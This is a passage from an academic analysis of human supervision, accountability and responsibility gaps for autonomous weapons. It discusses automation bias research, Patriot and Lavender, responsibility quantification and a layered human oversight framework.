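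The calculation optimistically assumes that the operator judges the hundredth picture as carefully as the first, and that the software's output does not influence her judgment.

### How readily people trust the machine

Automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, the operator follows a wrong suggestion, for example when the system flags a lorry full of pipes as a target. In an error of *omission*, she misses something, such as an ambulance parked behind the lorry, because the system did not flag it.

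In a 2006 article that Sharkey cites, the engineer Mary Cummings described tests of an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training people or telling them to check the recommendations does not by itself prevent it.

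Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how automation bias varies with people's knowledge of AI. They ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting with help from a human or an AI aid, and the researchers varied how competent they said the aid was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

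If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make an operator worse at supervising the weapon, because it might remove her distrust without teaching her when the system fails. But the participants were members of the public, and general knowledge of AI differs from experience with a particular weapon.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had a more accurate view of what AI can do and was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias.

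This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference between the two groups, since the academy selects its students and they also differ from the public in age and education. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's, because years of professional education may work where an instruction to check the screen does not. Neither experiment recreates an operator's shift with 175 flags an hour and lives at stake. The experiments give good reason to expect some automation bias in a weapon's operator, but they don't show how much.

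### Patriot in Iraq and Lavender in Gaza

Writers on supervision often cite the American Patriot air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. (Sharkey and others give the year as 2004.) The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had very little time to decide whether to fire. Sharkey treats the shootdowns as an example of what happens when people have little time to veto an attack.

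The Patriot shootdowns are good evidence that a human in the control room does not guarantee a correct decision. They are weaker evidence for automation bias, because several things went wrong at once. British investigators thought that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, leaving the Patriot crew without a signal that should have corrected the software. In 2005 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

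The dispute over Gaza concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to analyse large amounts of data and suggest people as possible targets. It is *decision support* rather than a weapon, since people decide on each attack and other forces carry it out. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported claims by unnamed intelligence officers that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a suggested target, mainly to check that it was a man. *Humanity in war*, an article in a journal of military ethics, notes that the Israeli military insists the system only helps analysts to identify targets.

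The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to check their account against military records. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a system can be purely advisory while the people it advises approve almost everything. If the officers are right, one person could approve up to 180 targets an hour, about the rate at which the twenty munitions produce flags. Formally, such approval would be level 3 or even level 2. The case suggests that an army could keep a person in the loop for every attack and still leave most of the selection to software.

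### Measuring the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to measure how much a person contributes in such a system. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018, final version 2020) uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

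Let *Y* be the software's label for a vehicle ("launcher" or "other") and *Z* the result (strike or no strike). The operator's share in the result is

share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*).

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether a strike will happen, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the label. In the model, any remaining uncertainty comes from the operator.

Suppose the software labels 50 of 100 vehicles "launcher" and 50 "other", and the operator can overrule it in either direction. If she always follows the label, anyone who knows the label also knows the result, so H(*Z* | *Y*) is 0 and her share is 0%. If she ignores the label and strikes half of each group, her share is 100%. If she overrules one label in ten in each group, then

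H(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

She still strikes 50 vehicles in all, so H(*Z*) is 1 and her share is 47%. If she overrules one in a hundred, her share drops to about 8%.

The invented munition flags 8.75 of the 205 vehicles in the square. If the operator correctly approves the 4.75 launchers and vetoes the 4 other vehicles, her share is still only about 27%, because the software has already ruled out nearly 200 vehicles that she never sees.

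Douer and Meyer go on to model a weapon whose operator and software each have separate information about a possible target. They call the ability to tell targets from similar objects *sensitivity*. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the software is, and wants the same results as its designers. The operator's share then depends mainly on which of the two has the higher sensitivity.

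| Software's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator in this model makes the final decision on every strike. Her share falls even without automation bias, because a rational person defers to a better judge. It rises if she and the designers want different things. When the software is three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for striking differ by a factor of more than ten. An operator who minds hitting civilians far more than the designers did would therefore overrule the software more often, even though she is worse at recognising targets.

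They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also note that approval and veto can give the same share, because in both cases the operator makes the final choice with the same information. This holds only because their model, as they acknowledge, ignores time. Once flags arrive faster than the operator can review them, approval and veto give very different results, as they did with the twenty munitions.

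The measure has two other limitations. An operator who overrules one label in ten at random has the same 47% share as one who corrects real mistakes, so a high share does not show good judgement. And if the software and a careful operator both classify every vehicle correctly, her share is zero because they always agree, even though she could have stopped any of the strikes. The measure describes how much her choices add to the software's on average, while Dahl's *M* describes what she could do if she chose to. An army needs both, because a supervisor can have complete power over each strike but hardly ever affect the outcome.

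### Influence from the system to the operator

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that supervision can give people the control that moral decisions require. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, she describes three limits.

Sharkey describes the *cognitive* limit, which is that people who work with fast machines fall back on automatic reasoning. She grants that training and experience might overcome this limit, but thinks AI makes it harder to overcome, because an operator needs a mental model of the system to notice when it fails.

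The *epistemic* limit concerns what anyone can know through the system. Software can process only what engineers can turn into data. Engineers can train it to label a chair or a cat, but friendship, enmity and other social relations are much harder to label. The software can't detect what doesn't fit its categories, so the operator may never see it on the screen. The operator may also be unable to find out why a neural network produced a given label.

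Speed places a *temporal* limit on human supervision. Armies want these systems largely because they are fast, but that speed leaves a person less time to intervene. Schwarz gives the example of a ship's gun such as the Phalanx, which responds within seconds.

In a longer paper, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she extends the argument to systems that leave the final choice to a person. One is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that was meant to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. Sharkey was willing to accept this level of control, his level 2, but the programme's purpose was to reduce the time he thought such control needed.

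Schwarz objects to the assumption that technology is a neutral tool which people use as they please. She draws on Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who studied how people work with computers. People cannot observe each other's intentions directly, so they infer them from behaviour. Suchman found that people treat opaque machines in much the same way, and so credit them with more intelligence and authority than the evidence supports.

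In *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* (2024), Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber argue that autonomy belongs to the *assemblage* of people, software, data and procedures, not to people or machines by themselves. The parts of an assemblage change one another in use. Designers build assumptions about users into an interface, users learn to work in the way it allows, and some software then adapts to what users do.

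Hälterlein and Weber's main example is a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to connect fighter aircraft and drones. Its screen shows an aerial view with a vehicle that the software has labelled as a Russian air defence system, with a probability of 83%. Red squares mark the vehicle's "cannon" and "radar", green ticks appear beside "rules of engagement" and "signals intelligence", and buttons let the operator investigate further. Hälterlein and Weber argue that if she investigates every vehicle, the system loses most of its speed advantage, and if she doesn't, she has to rely on the software's label. They also point out that someone has chosen the threshold above which a vehicle appears as a probable target. A low threshold causes more false alarms and a high one hides real targets, so even before she looks at the screen, this choice affects which mistakes she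 is likely to make.

Dahl's measure can express this influence too. Suppose that an operator who sees an unlabelled picture of the pipe lorry would order a strike with a probability of 0.05, but that the label "launcher, 97%" raises this to 0.70. The label's effect on her is

*M* = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a machine can exercise power, a possibility Verdiesen and her co-authors allow. Here, the person who is supposed to exercise power over the weapon is herself influenced by its software, and indirectly by the engineers who chose its labels and thresholds. The software has no aims of its own in this case, which is consistent with executive autonomy.

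Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful human control of such a system is impossible without giving up the benefits of acceleration, and doubtful even then. The first claim is persuasive, but the second rests largely on the opacity of neural networks and seems too strong. An operator can check whether the vehicle on her screen is a lorry without knowing how the network classified it, just as a commander can check a scout's report without knowing how the scout's brain works. She does need a clear picture and enough time. Hälterlein and Weber's account of people and machines also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a strike, a question they leave open.

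### Can design, training and a slower pace restore control?

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) reply to these criticisms from an engineering perspective. The group, based at the Dutch research organisation TNO, accepts that control means little unless a person has enough time and knows enough about the situation, but treats this as a problem that designers can solve. They argue that people should make as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when they have time to think, and use real-time control for late adjustments. Designers must also avoid giving the operator an impossible task. The group's example is a car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in difficult motorway traffic, so that the driver may get the blame without ever really having been in control.

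The same chapter lists three reasons why armed forces want autonomy: radio links fail, events move too fast, and there are too many machines for people to operate individually. Each of these also makes supervision difficult, so a design that restores supervision will tend to take away some of what an army wanted from the weapon. The invented example gives an idea of how much.

If a proper check takes one minute, the twenty munitions create 175 minutes of checking every hour. Three operators would have to work almost without a pause, and four would have a little slack. With fewer operators, the commander has to launch fewer munitions or have each search more slowly.

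Limits set in advance help more than extra staff. If reconnaissance has confined each munition to a plateau with 5 launchers and 20 other vehicles, twenty munitions still searching for an hour produce 103 flags instead of 175. Only 8 of those flags are wrong, compared with 80 before, and two operators could check all 103. The drawback is that an operator who approves every flag will now be right 92% of the time, which is likely to make her trust the software more. But even if operators became so careless that they caught only half of the 8 mistakes, 4 wrong strikes would get through, compared with 8 if careful operators caught 90% of the 80 mistakes in the full squares.

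Better interfaces help if they give the operator information the software does not have. In Douer and Meyer's model, a person contributes most when she has her own source of information or is better at the task than the software. Red squares around a cannon and a radar only display the software's classification. A second camera angle, or a call to a patrol that can see the road, could show that the apparent launch tubes are steel pipes. Designers could also ask her to describe the vehicle before she sees the software's label, so that it cannot influence her description. This takes longer, and it works only for features that the sensors can show.

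The effect of training is harder to judge. The 2026 comparison with the Military Academy suggests that training can reduce automation bias, while older research found that telling people to check did not. An army could test its own operators in exercises by mixing known mistakes into flags that arrive at the expected pace, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. If an operator catches 18 of 20 mistakes when she has a minute per flag but only 6 of 20 when she has 21 seconds, training has not made up for the lack of time.

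Cummings is more pessimistic. According to Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, she doubts that control is meaningful when people must decide under pressure, and proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people establish during development that the weapon will stay within bounds. People would then do most of their part before launch, and later changes could invalidate their judgment.

John Williams argues that participants in the debate picture the person exercising judgement as rational, Western and implicitly male, and leave out the people who live where these weapons are most likely to operate. This matters for supervision because more time does not help an operator who lacks the knowledge to interpret what she sees. Someone from a farming district might recognise the rakes on the truck at once, while an operator on another continent could study the picture for a minute and still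 mistake them for rifles.

However a ship's gun is designed, its crew has less than a minute to deal with each incoming missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept giving the crew only a veto in this case because the gun fires at objects with nobody inside. The crew's judgement matters most when they decide whether to turn on the automatic mode. They should turn it on only after checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft is near.

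## Accountability after an attack

Suppose the invented munition strikes the lorry full of pipes and kills its driver. The strike destroys the munition, but an inquiry can still question the people who built, launched and supervised it. Verdiesen and her co-authors care about control largely because they hold that people need control over what they do to be able to account for it.

### An actor and a forum

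Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An army that only posts a video of a strike on its website is being transparent but not accountable, because nobody has to answer questions about it. The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman who can only publish findings still counts as a forum if parliament may act on them. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, alongside orders, laws and financial incentives.

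A munition could supply some of what a forum needs, such as a log of what its sensors detected, and one that carried a language model might produce a justification in words. But it could not face consequences, because nothing that happened to it afterwards would matter to it. The commander can explain why he chose that square and can lose his post if the explanation is poor. A company can also be an actor, since people speak and act for it.

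Holding people to account can stand in for power over the weapon only so far as the prospect of an inquiry changes what they do beforehand. Suppose a commander who expects no inquiry orders reconnaissance with a probability of 0.3, and one who expects to answer for every wrong strike orders it with a probability of 0.8. After reconnaissance, he confines the munition to the plateau, where it flags 0.4 wrong vehicles on average. Otherwise it searches the full square and flags 4. If it strikes everything it flags, the expected number of wrong strikes without the prospect of an inquiry is

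0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 4 = 2.92,

and with it

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.12.

The prospect of an inquiry that may not sit until next year has thus prevented more than half of the wrong strikes. It works only by influencing the commander's decisions before launch, and only if he thinks someone will find out what happened. It does not protect people who put up hospital tents after the launch. Accountability can therefore replace some of the missing power over the weapon, but not the power to stop it in flight.

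### The argument for a responsibility gap

An actor can be accountable without being to blame, because its account may show that it did nothing wrong. The best-known arguments about autonomous machines concern whether anyone can fairly be blamed.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts, been free to decide, and had suitable alternatives.
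2. A manufacturer normally transfers control to the operator through the manual, which specifies how the machine behaves. The operator answers for a machine that behaves as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Neither therefore has enough control, and nobody can justly answer for the harm.

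He illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The third premise fits a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower by trial and error, and so has to make some errors. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Its makers may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum overall, but they could not have predicted that particular wait.

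The third premise doesn't hold for the invented munition, whose software stays the same throughout the flight and whose error rate the engineers have measured. For weapons, such statistics do seem to help settle responsibility, although Matthias says in a footnote that they don't, because they cannot rule out a particular error. A commander who sends the munition into the full square can know that nearly half the vehicles it flags will be the wrong ones. He doesn't know which, but he knows enough to be held responsible for taking the risk. Miller (2025), in an article on autonomous weapons and collective responsibility, likewise holds people responsible for deploying a weapon that they knew, or should have known, to be unpredictable.

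*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) presents the harder case, in which an aircraft run by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what it was doing and had reasons for it, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow's main moral premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If nobody can be, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin. He accepts that in some accidents nobody is responsible, but he rejects weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He then considers who might be held responsible.

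- *The programmer* is responsible if the software was negligent work. But the makers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the more its choices reflect its own experience. Blaming the makers would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- *The commander* is the candidate that armies prefer. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. He thinks it breaks down once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.
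- *The machine* could lose wages, go to prison or be destroyed. But to count as punishment, this would have to make it suffer, and in a way that would leave us feeling we had wronged it if it proved innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Sending it into battle would be as grave as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear full responsibility. An army that uses the weapons must either wrong the victims by leaving nobody responsible or wrong an officer by punishing him for something he could not control. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

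The argument is strong if the machine has the kind of autonomy Sparrow describes, with its own desires, beliefs and values. The Harpy and the invented munition are closer to his artillery shell than to his robot. Verdiesen and her co-authors cite the gap he describes as a reason for concern, but they attribute only executive autonomy even to a fully autonomous weapon. If they are right, the weapon serves ends that people have given it, and Sparrow's case against blaming the commander is much weaker.

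A smaller difficulty is that the commander may have had no way of knowing that this lorry would match the profile. If so, his ignorance excuses him, just as it would if a soldier had made the same mistake.

### The commander, the group and the state

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the gap argument's assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The test is roughly whether the harm depends on what the commander does, even if another agent's choice comes in between. Here it does, because the driver would be alive if the commander had kept the munition on the ground.

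If everyone who could have prevented a strike were responsible for it, responsibility would extend too far, to people such as the mechanic who fuelled the launch vehicle. The commander differs from the mechanic in what he could foresee and limit. Wood (2026) argues that limits on targets and use, set before launch, keep the person who deploys a weapon responsible even if nobody can control it afterwards. His example is a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable, but which the owner can adjust only in the early morning. A colleague with a medical condition is due to visit. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and the colleague suffers. The thermostat was under the owner's control throughout, and he was at fault because he forgot about his guest. The example depends on the owner having known that the guest was coming. If the colleague had arrived unannounced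 at noon, it would be hard to blame the owner for the cold.

Launching a weapon involves many people, which creates what Bovens calls the problem of *many hands*. An organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. A forum can respond in four ways.

| Strategy | Whom a forum would call over the lorry | Main difficulty |
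|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The army or the ministry as a body | In 2007 most European countries exempted organs of the state from criminal liability |
| Hierarchical | The minister or top commander, who then questions subordinates | The person at the top may have done nothing wrong |
| Collective | Any member of the unit | It treats the officer who chose the square like the clerk who filed the order |
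| Individual | Each person, for his or her own contribution | The forum has to reconstruct what everyone did |

Bovens considers the individual strategy by far the fairest for imposing sanctions. Miller's version of group responsibility is more discriminating than the collective strategy. He holds people jointly responsible for a result if each knowingly contributes to a shared end. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is morally responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. Miller also thinks an army could close gaps in responsibility by designing roles in which particular people take on duties in advance. He suggests that a whole unit might be criminally liable for a very bad joint outcome, with heavier penalties for its commanders.

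Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command for an answer to Sparrow. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which someone of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. This guarantees that there is someone to blame, and a general who signs such a check has a good reason to insist on tight limits. But signing it gives him no more control over the munition. If he takes the blame for an error that nobody could have foreseen, he is still treated unfairly in the way Sparrow describes, although he has consented to it.

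The law separates the state's responsibility from that of individuals. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch advisory committee, explains that a state is responsible for conduct that breaches its obligations and is attributable to it. The breach need not cause damage, and it can happen before any attack, for instance when a state develops a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. The state can therefore be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime. But it is not responsible without a breach, and if everyone involved took all feasible precautions and the munition still hit the lorry, there may have been no breach by anyone.

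Individuals are harder to convict because, according to Boutin, a war crime requires intent or awareness of the consequences, and an operator with little control over the weapon may have had neither. Some lawyers would extend liability to people who foresaw and accepted a risk to civilians, which could cover a commander who ignored a known error rate. Boutin would hold programmers criminally liable only for intentional wrongs, because going further would probably make them scapegoats, and she recommends civil liability for careless design.

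*Command responsibility*, a separate doctrine, makes superiors liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew of their crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits a commander whose operator deliberately attacks civilians, but it is hard to apply when the subordinate is the munition itself, because a machine without intentions cannot commit the underlying crime and the commander cannot punish it. Boutin reports arguments for applying the doctrine to commanders who fail to limit a weapon's use. It seems simpler to charge such a commander for his own decision to launch.

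### Answerable without control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps do not exist. They argued that some harms are nobody's fault, and that where blame is due, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They worry instead about a *control gap*, in which a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of the guidance control it should imitate, and so exposes people to unacceptable risk. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

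Suppose an army may accept at most one wrong strike in ten. In the full square, about 46% of the munition's strikes would be wrong. That is a control gap, even if a general has accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the munition does and the government is ready to pay compensation. On the plateau, about 8% would be wrong, which meets the standard. If the munition hits a lorry there, the army may find nobody to blame, even though there was no control gap.

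Their control gap concerns how reliably the machine behaves. It differs from the practical gap in power-oriented control, because a munition might be reliable enough to have no control gap in their sense even though its commander cannot call it back. The commander may be fully answerable for the launch in either case, so finding someone answerable for a strike is poor evidence that anyone controlled the weapon when it struck.

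### Three ways for an account to fail

Even when somebody is responsible, a forum may never get a proper account. Verdiesen and her co-authors identify three *accountability gaps*.

A *technical* gap exists if the system's design makes it impossible to retrieve information about what it did. The munition that hit the lorry kept its log on board, so the log burned with it. Engineers could design such munitions to transmit a short record before impact, though jamming might block the transmission. The target profile, the match threshold and the boundary the operator entered should still be on a computer at the base. These show what people decided, but not what the munition detected.

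A *socio-technical* gap exists if the record is available but the operator lacks the skill or knowledge to interpret it. Suppose the log reached the base and reads "launcher, 0.97". An engineer might see that the software had relied on the outline of the pipes, but the operator can tell the inquiry only that the number was high. Verdiesen and her co-authors add that people may also lack the motivation to interpret a system's behaviour if nobody will ask them about it.

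A *governance* gap exists if no institution requires people to account for an attack. For example, after a strike in a remote valley, the log may be complete and the operator may understand it, but no court, inspector or parliamentary committee ever asks to see the report the unit filed. An institution that demanded an account would also protect junior staff, who may otherwise bear the consequences of their superiors' decisions.

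In Bovens's terms, the technical and socio-technical gaps leave the actor unable to explain its conduct, and the governance gap means there is no forum to hear the explanation. The governance gap can exist without autonomous weapons. In 2010 Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, described an "accountability vacuum" around targeted killings because states would not disclose what safeguards they used or how they investigated wrongful deaths. Closing the technical gap with better logs would do little about this, because an army could keep the logs secret, and then only the army could use them.

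### Blaming the nearest person

A forum may also get an account from the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure that the operator had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve was stuck open but a light on the control panel led the staff to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

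The operator who supervises twenty munitions with only a veto is an obvious candidate for blame. In one hour, the munitions strike 31 wrong vehicles. She misjudges five or six of them and has no time to look at the other 25 or so. If investigators asked only why she had not used her veto, they would blame her for all 31.

A fairer test is whether a competent, rested colleague with the same pictures and the same time would have done better. That colleague might have caught one or two of the strikes she misjudged, but would not have had time for the other 25 either. For those, investigators should question the commander who gave one operator 20 munitions.

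Miller reaches a similar conclusion about a weapon that faces a single attacker with civilians nearby. The operator can physically override it but has no time to judge whether she should. Miller holds the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon responsible for the outcome. If the weapon is defending against many attackers, however, he would hold the operator responsible for failing to stop the whole process when the rules required her to. Likewise, if the operator of the twenty munitions had a button that suspended all of them, and orders to press it when flags began to accumulate, she could fairly be held responsible for not pressing it.

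The operator risks unfair blame partly because her actions are so easy to trace. An army's software may record every click she makes, to the second, while the decision to employ one operator instead of four may be recorded only in the minutes of a planning meeting. Logs meant to close the technical gap can then make the crumple zone worse. Investigators also need the meeting minutes, the test results that the engineers gave the commander, and a record of how long the designers allowed for a veto.

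## A framework that joins technical, human and institutional control

Only an institution with the right powers can question the commander who gave one operator twenty munitions. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum think the debate on meaningful human control has neglected such institutions because most participants have concentrated on one person and one machine. They propose the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, a grid that sorts means of control by layer and by time. Verdiesen develops the grid further in her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), which she wrote while working for the Dutch army.

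### Nine blocks

The grid has three layers, which come from a model of cyberspace. The *technical* layer covers the machine's inputs, feedback and outputs. The *socio-technical* layer covers its users, who have to set limits, understand what the machine is doing and account for it later. The *governance* layer covers the institutions that supervise those users. Each layer has three blocks, for the periods before, during and after the weapon's use.

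From the governance perspective, control depends on which institutions supervise conduct. Verdiesen and her co-authors draw an example from Udo Pesch's work on the responsibility of engineers. Engineers answer partly to the market, partly to the state and partly to science, so no single forum regularly asks them to build moral values into their designs. Their codes of conduct are often too weak to make up for this, and people may discover a design's moral effects only once it is in use.

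According to the philosopher Robert Goodin, supervisors who see to it that something happens must satisfy themselves that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't. A minister who merely hears that no hospital was hit does not meet this standard.

Verdiesen and her co-authors filled in the grid with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons.

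| Block | Kind of control | Dutch instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance, before | Supervision in advance | A mission mandate from the UN or NATO, which sets the tasks but does not go into the use of weapons |
| 2. Governance, during | Oversight | The targeting process |
| 3. Governance, after | Review | A published evaluation for parliament, and sometimes a second one five years later |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Limits on use | Rules of engagement, command relationships and an area of responsibility |
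| 5. Socio-technical, during | Ongoing control | A forward air controller, who directs air strikes and can use different levels of control over a weapon's release |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Accountability | An after-action report on each use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
| 7. Technical, before | Input | The weapon control status, a setting that fixes the level of control over the weapon |
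| 8. Technical, during | Feedback | Guidance, in missiles that have it; most weapons have no feedback after launch |
| 9. Technical, after | Output | An assessment of the damage |

The blocks depend on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine the options for the weapon control status. After an attack, information travels the other way, from the damage assessment to the after-action report and then to the review. The review's findings should influence the next mandate, but this connection is often missing even for ordinary weapons, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the Netherlands conducts the review.

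### Two empty blocks

For a fully autonomous weapon, Verdiesen and her co-authors find two empty blocks, both in the middle column. In block 5, nobody has ongoing control over the weapon's specific actions. In block 2, no independent institution monitors the weapon while it operates.

The gap in block 5 follows from executive autonomy. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, if the munition (*x*) is autonomous about the choice of which vehicle to strike (*μ*) with respect to the operator (*y*), then she does not make that choice. Engineers could let her direct each choice only by removing that autonomy.

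A person can still stop a munition that has executive autonomy, just as a dispatcher can cancel a delivery even if the courier picks her own route. Verdiesen and her co-authors rule this out by adopting the Dutch advisory bodies' definition, under which nobody can stop an attack after launch. An army could fill part of block 5 by giving the munition a receiver for stop commands, and still let the software select targets.

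Block 5 also counts as empty only if ongoing control means influencing the weapon's specific actions. The block would be full under Verdiesen and her co-authors' definition, in which people set the goals and leave the actions open.

Executive autonomy doesn't cause the gap in block 2, because how a machine selects targets doesn't determine whether an inspector is watching. If the munition has a link, a parliament could post an inspector beside the operator to see what she sees. Independent monitoring was also missing before autonomous weapons. The Dutch armed forces run their own targeting process, and no outside institution monitors it when the weapon is a piloted aircraft. Verdiesen and her co-authors let this process fill block 2 for ordinary weapons but require an independent institution for autonomous ones. The stricter standard may be justified, since a pilot can refuse an order or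 testify later. But an army would presumably run the same targeting process for both kinds of weapon, so the block becomes empty because the standard has changed.

### From a value to something observable

The 2020 paper left three remedies for later research: a monitoring process in block 2, a mechanism in block 5, or a technical mechanism in block 8 to control the system's goal. In the thesis, Verdiesen relies mainly on the Glass Box method. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues designed it in *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) for systems whose inner workings people cannot inspect. The method leaves the system closed and puts explicit limits on its inputs and outputs.

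The method has two stages. In the *interpretation* stage, people translate a value into norms and the norms into observable requirements. They state each step in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a system that decides on mortgages, they might agree that, from the customer's point of view, revealing only what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting privacy. This requires the bank to enter no other personal data. In the *observation* stage, people or software check whether the system meets the requirements.

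Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to check. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a neural network trained on a bank's past decisions so that it treats similar applicants alike. Verifying that its decisions never differ from those in similar cases by more than a certain percentage is much harder, because it requires data on many applicants.

Verdiesen extends the method to operators, so that norms also cover steps such as safety checks and authorisations. People have to repeat the interpretation stage whenever the context changes. She treats the weapon itself as a black box, partly because manufacturers often keep their software secret and its overseers may lack the technical background to understand it.

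For the invented munition, a chain might look like this:

- *Value:* protection of the sick and wounded.
- *Norm:* the munition does not strike near a hospital.
- *Requirement 1:* before launch, the operator loads a list of hospitals that is less than an hour old.
- *Requirement 2:* every strike falls at least 300 metres from every hospital on the list.

In this square, meeting both requirements counts as following the norm, and following the norm counts as upholding the value. If the munition transmits its position just before impact and a strike falls 240 metres from a listed hospital, the strike fails requirement 2 and therefore breaches the norm. The army has a record of the breach and can establish it without knowing why the software chose that vehicle.

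The chain opens people's choices to dispute. A doctor can object that 300 metres is too close for this warhead, and a lawyer that an hour is too long.

But if medics put up tents twenty minutes after launch and the munition hits the tents, both requirements are still met, and the method would show that the army had protected the sick. The checks on the weapon then have the same problem with proxies as its target profile. A strike on the lorry full of pipes would also pass a check on area, time and match threshold. Requiring every object struck to be a launcher would catch that mistake, but only after somebody had examined the wreck.

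An invented case in the thesis shows how a translation can go wrong. An armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of improvised bombs. It finds three people behind a rock, aiming weapons at the soldiers, and its facial recognition software identifies them as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence. It attacks by itself. The army's review then discovers that the software was 100% confident about two of the people and 97% confident about the third. It had used the average for the group:

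(100 + 100 + 97) / 3 = 99.

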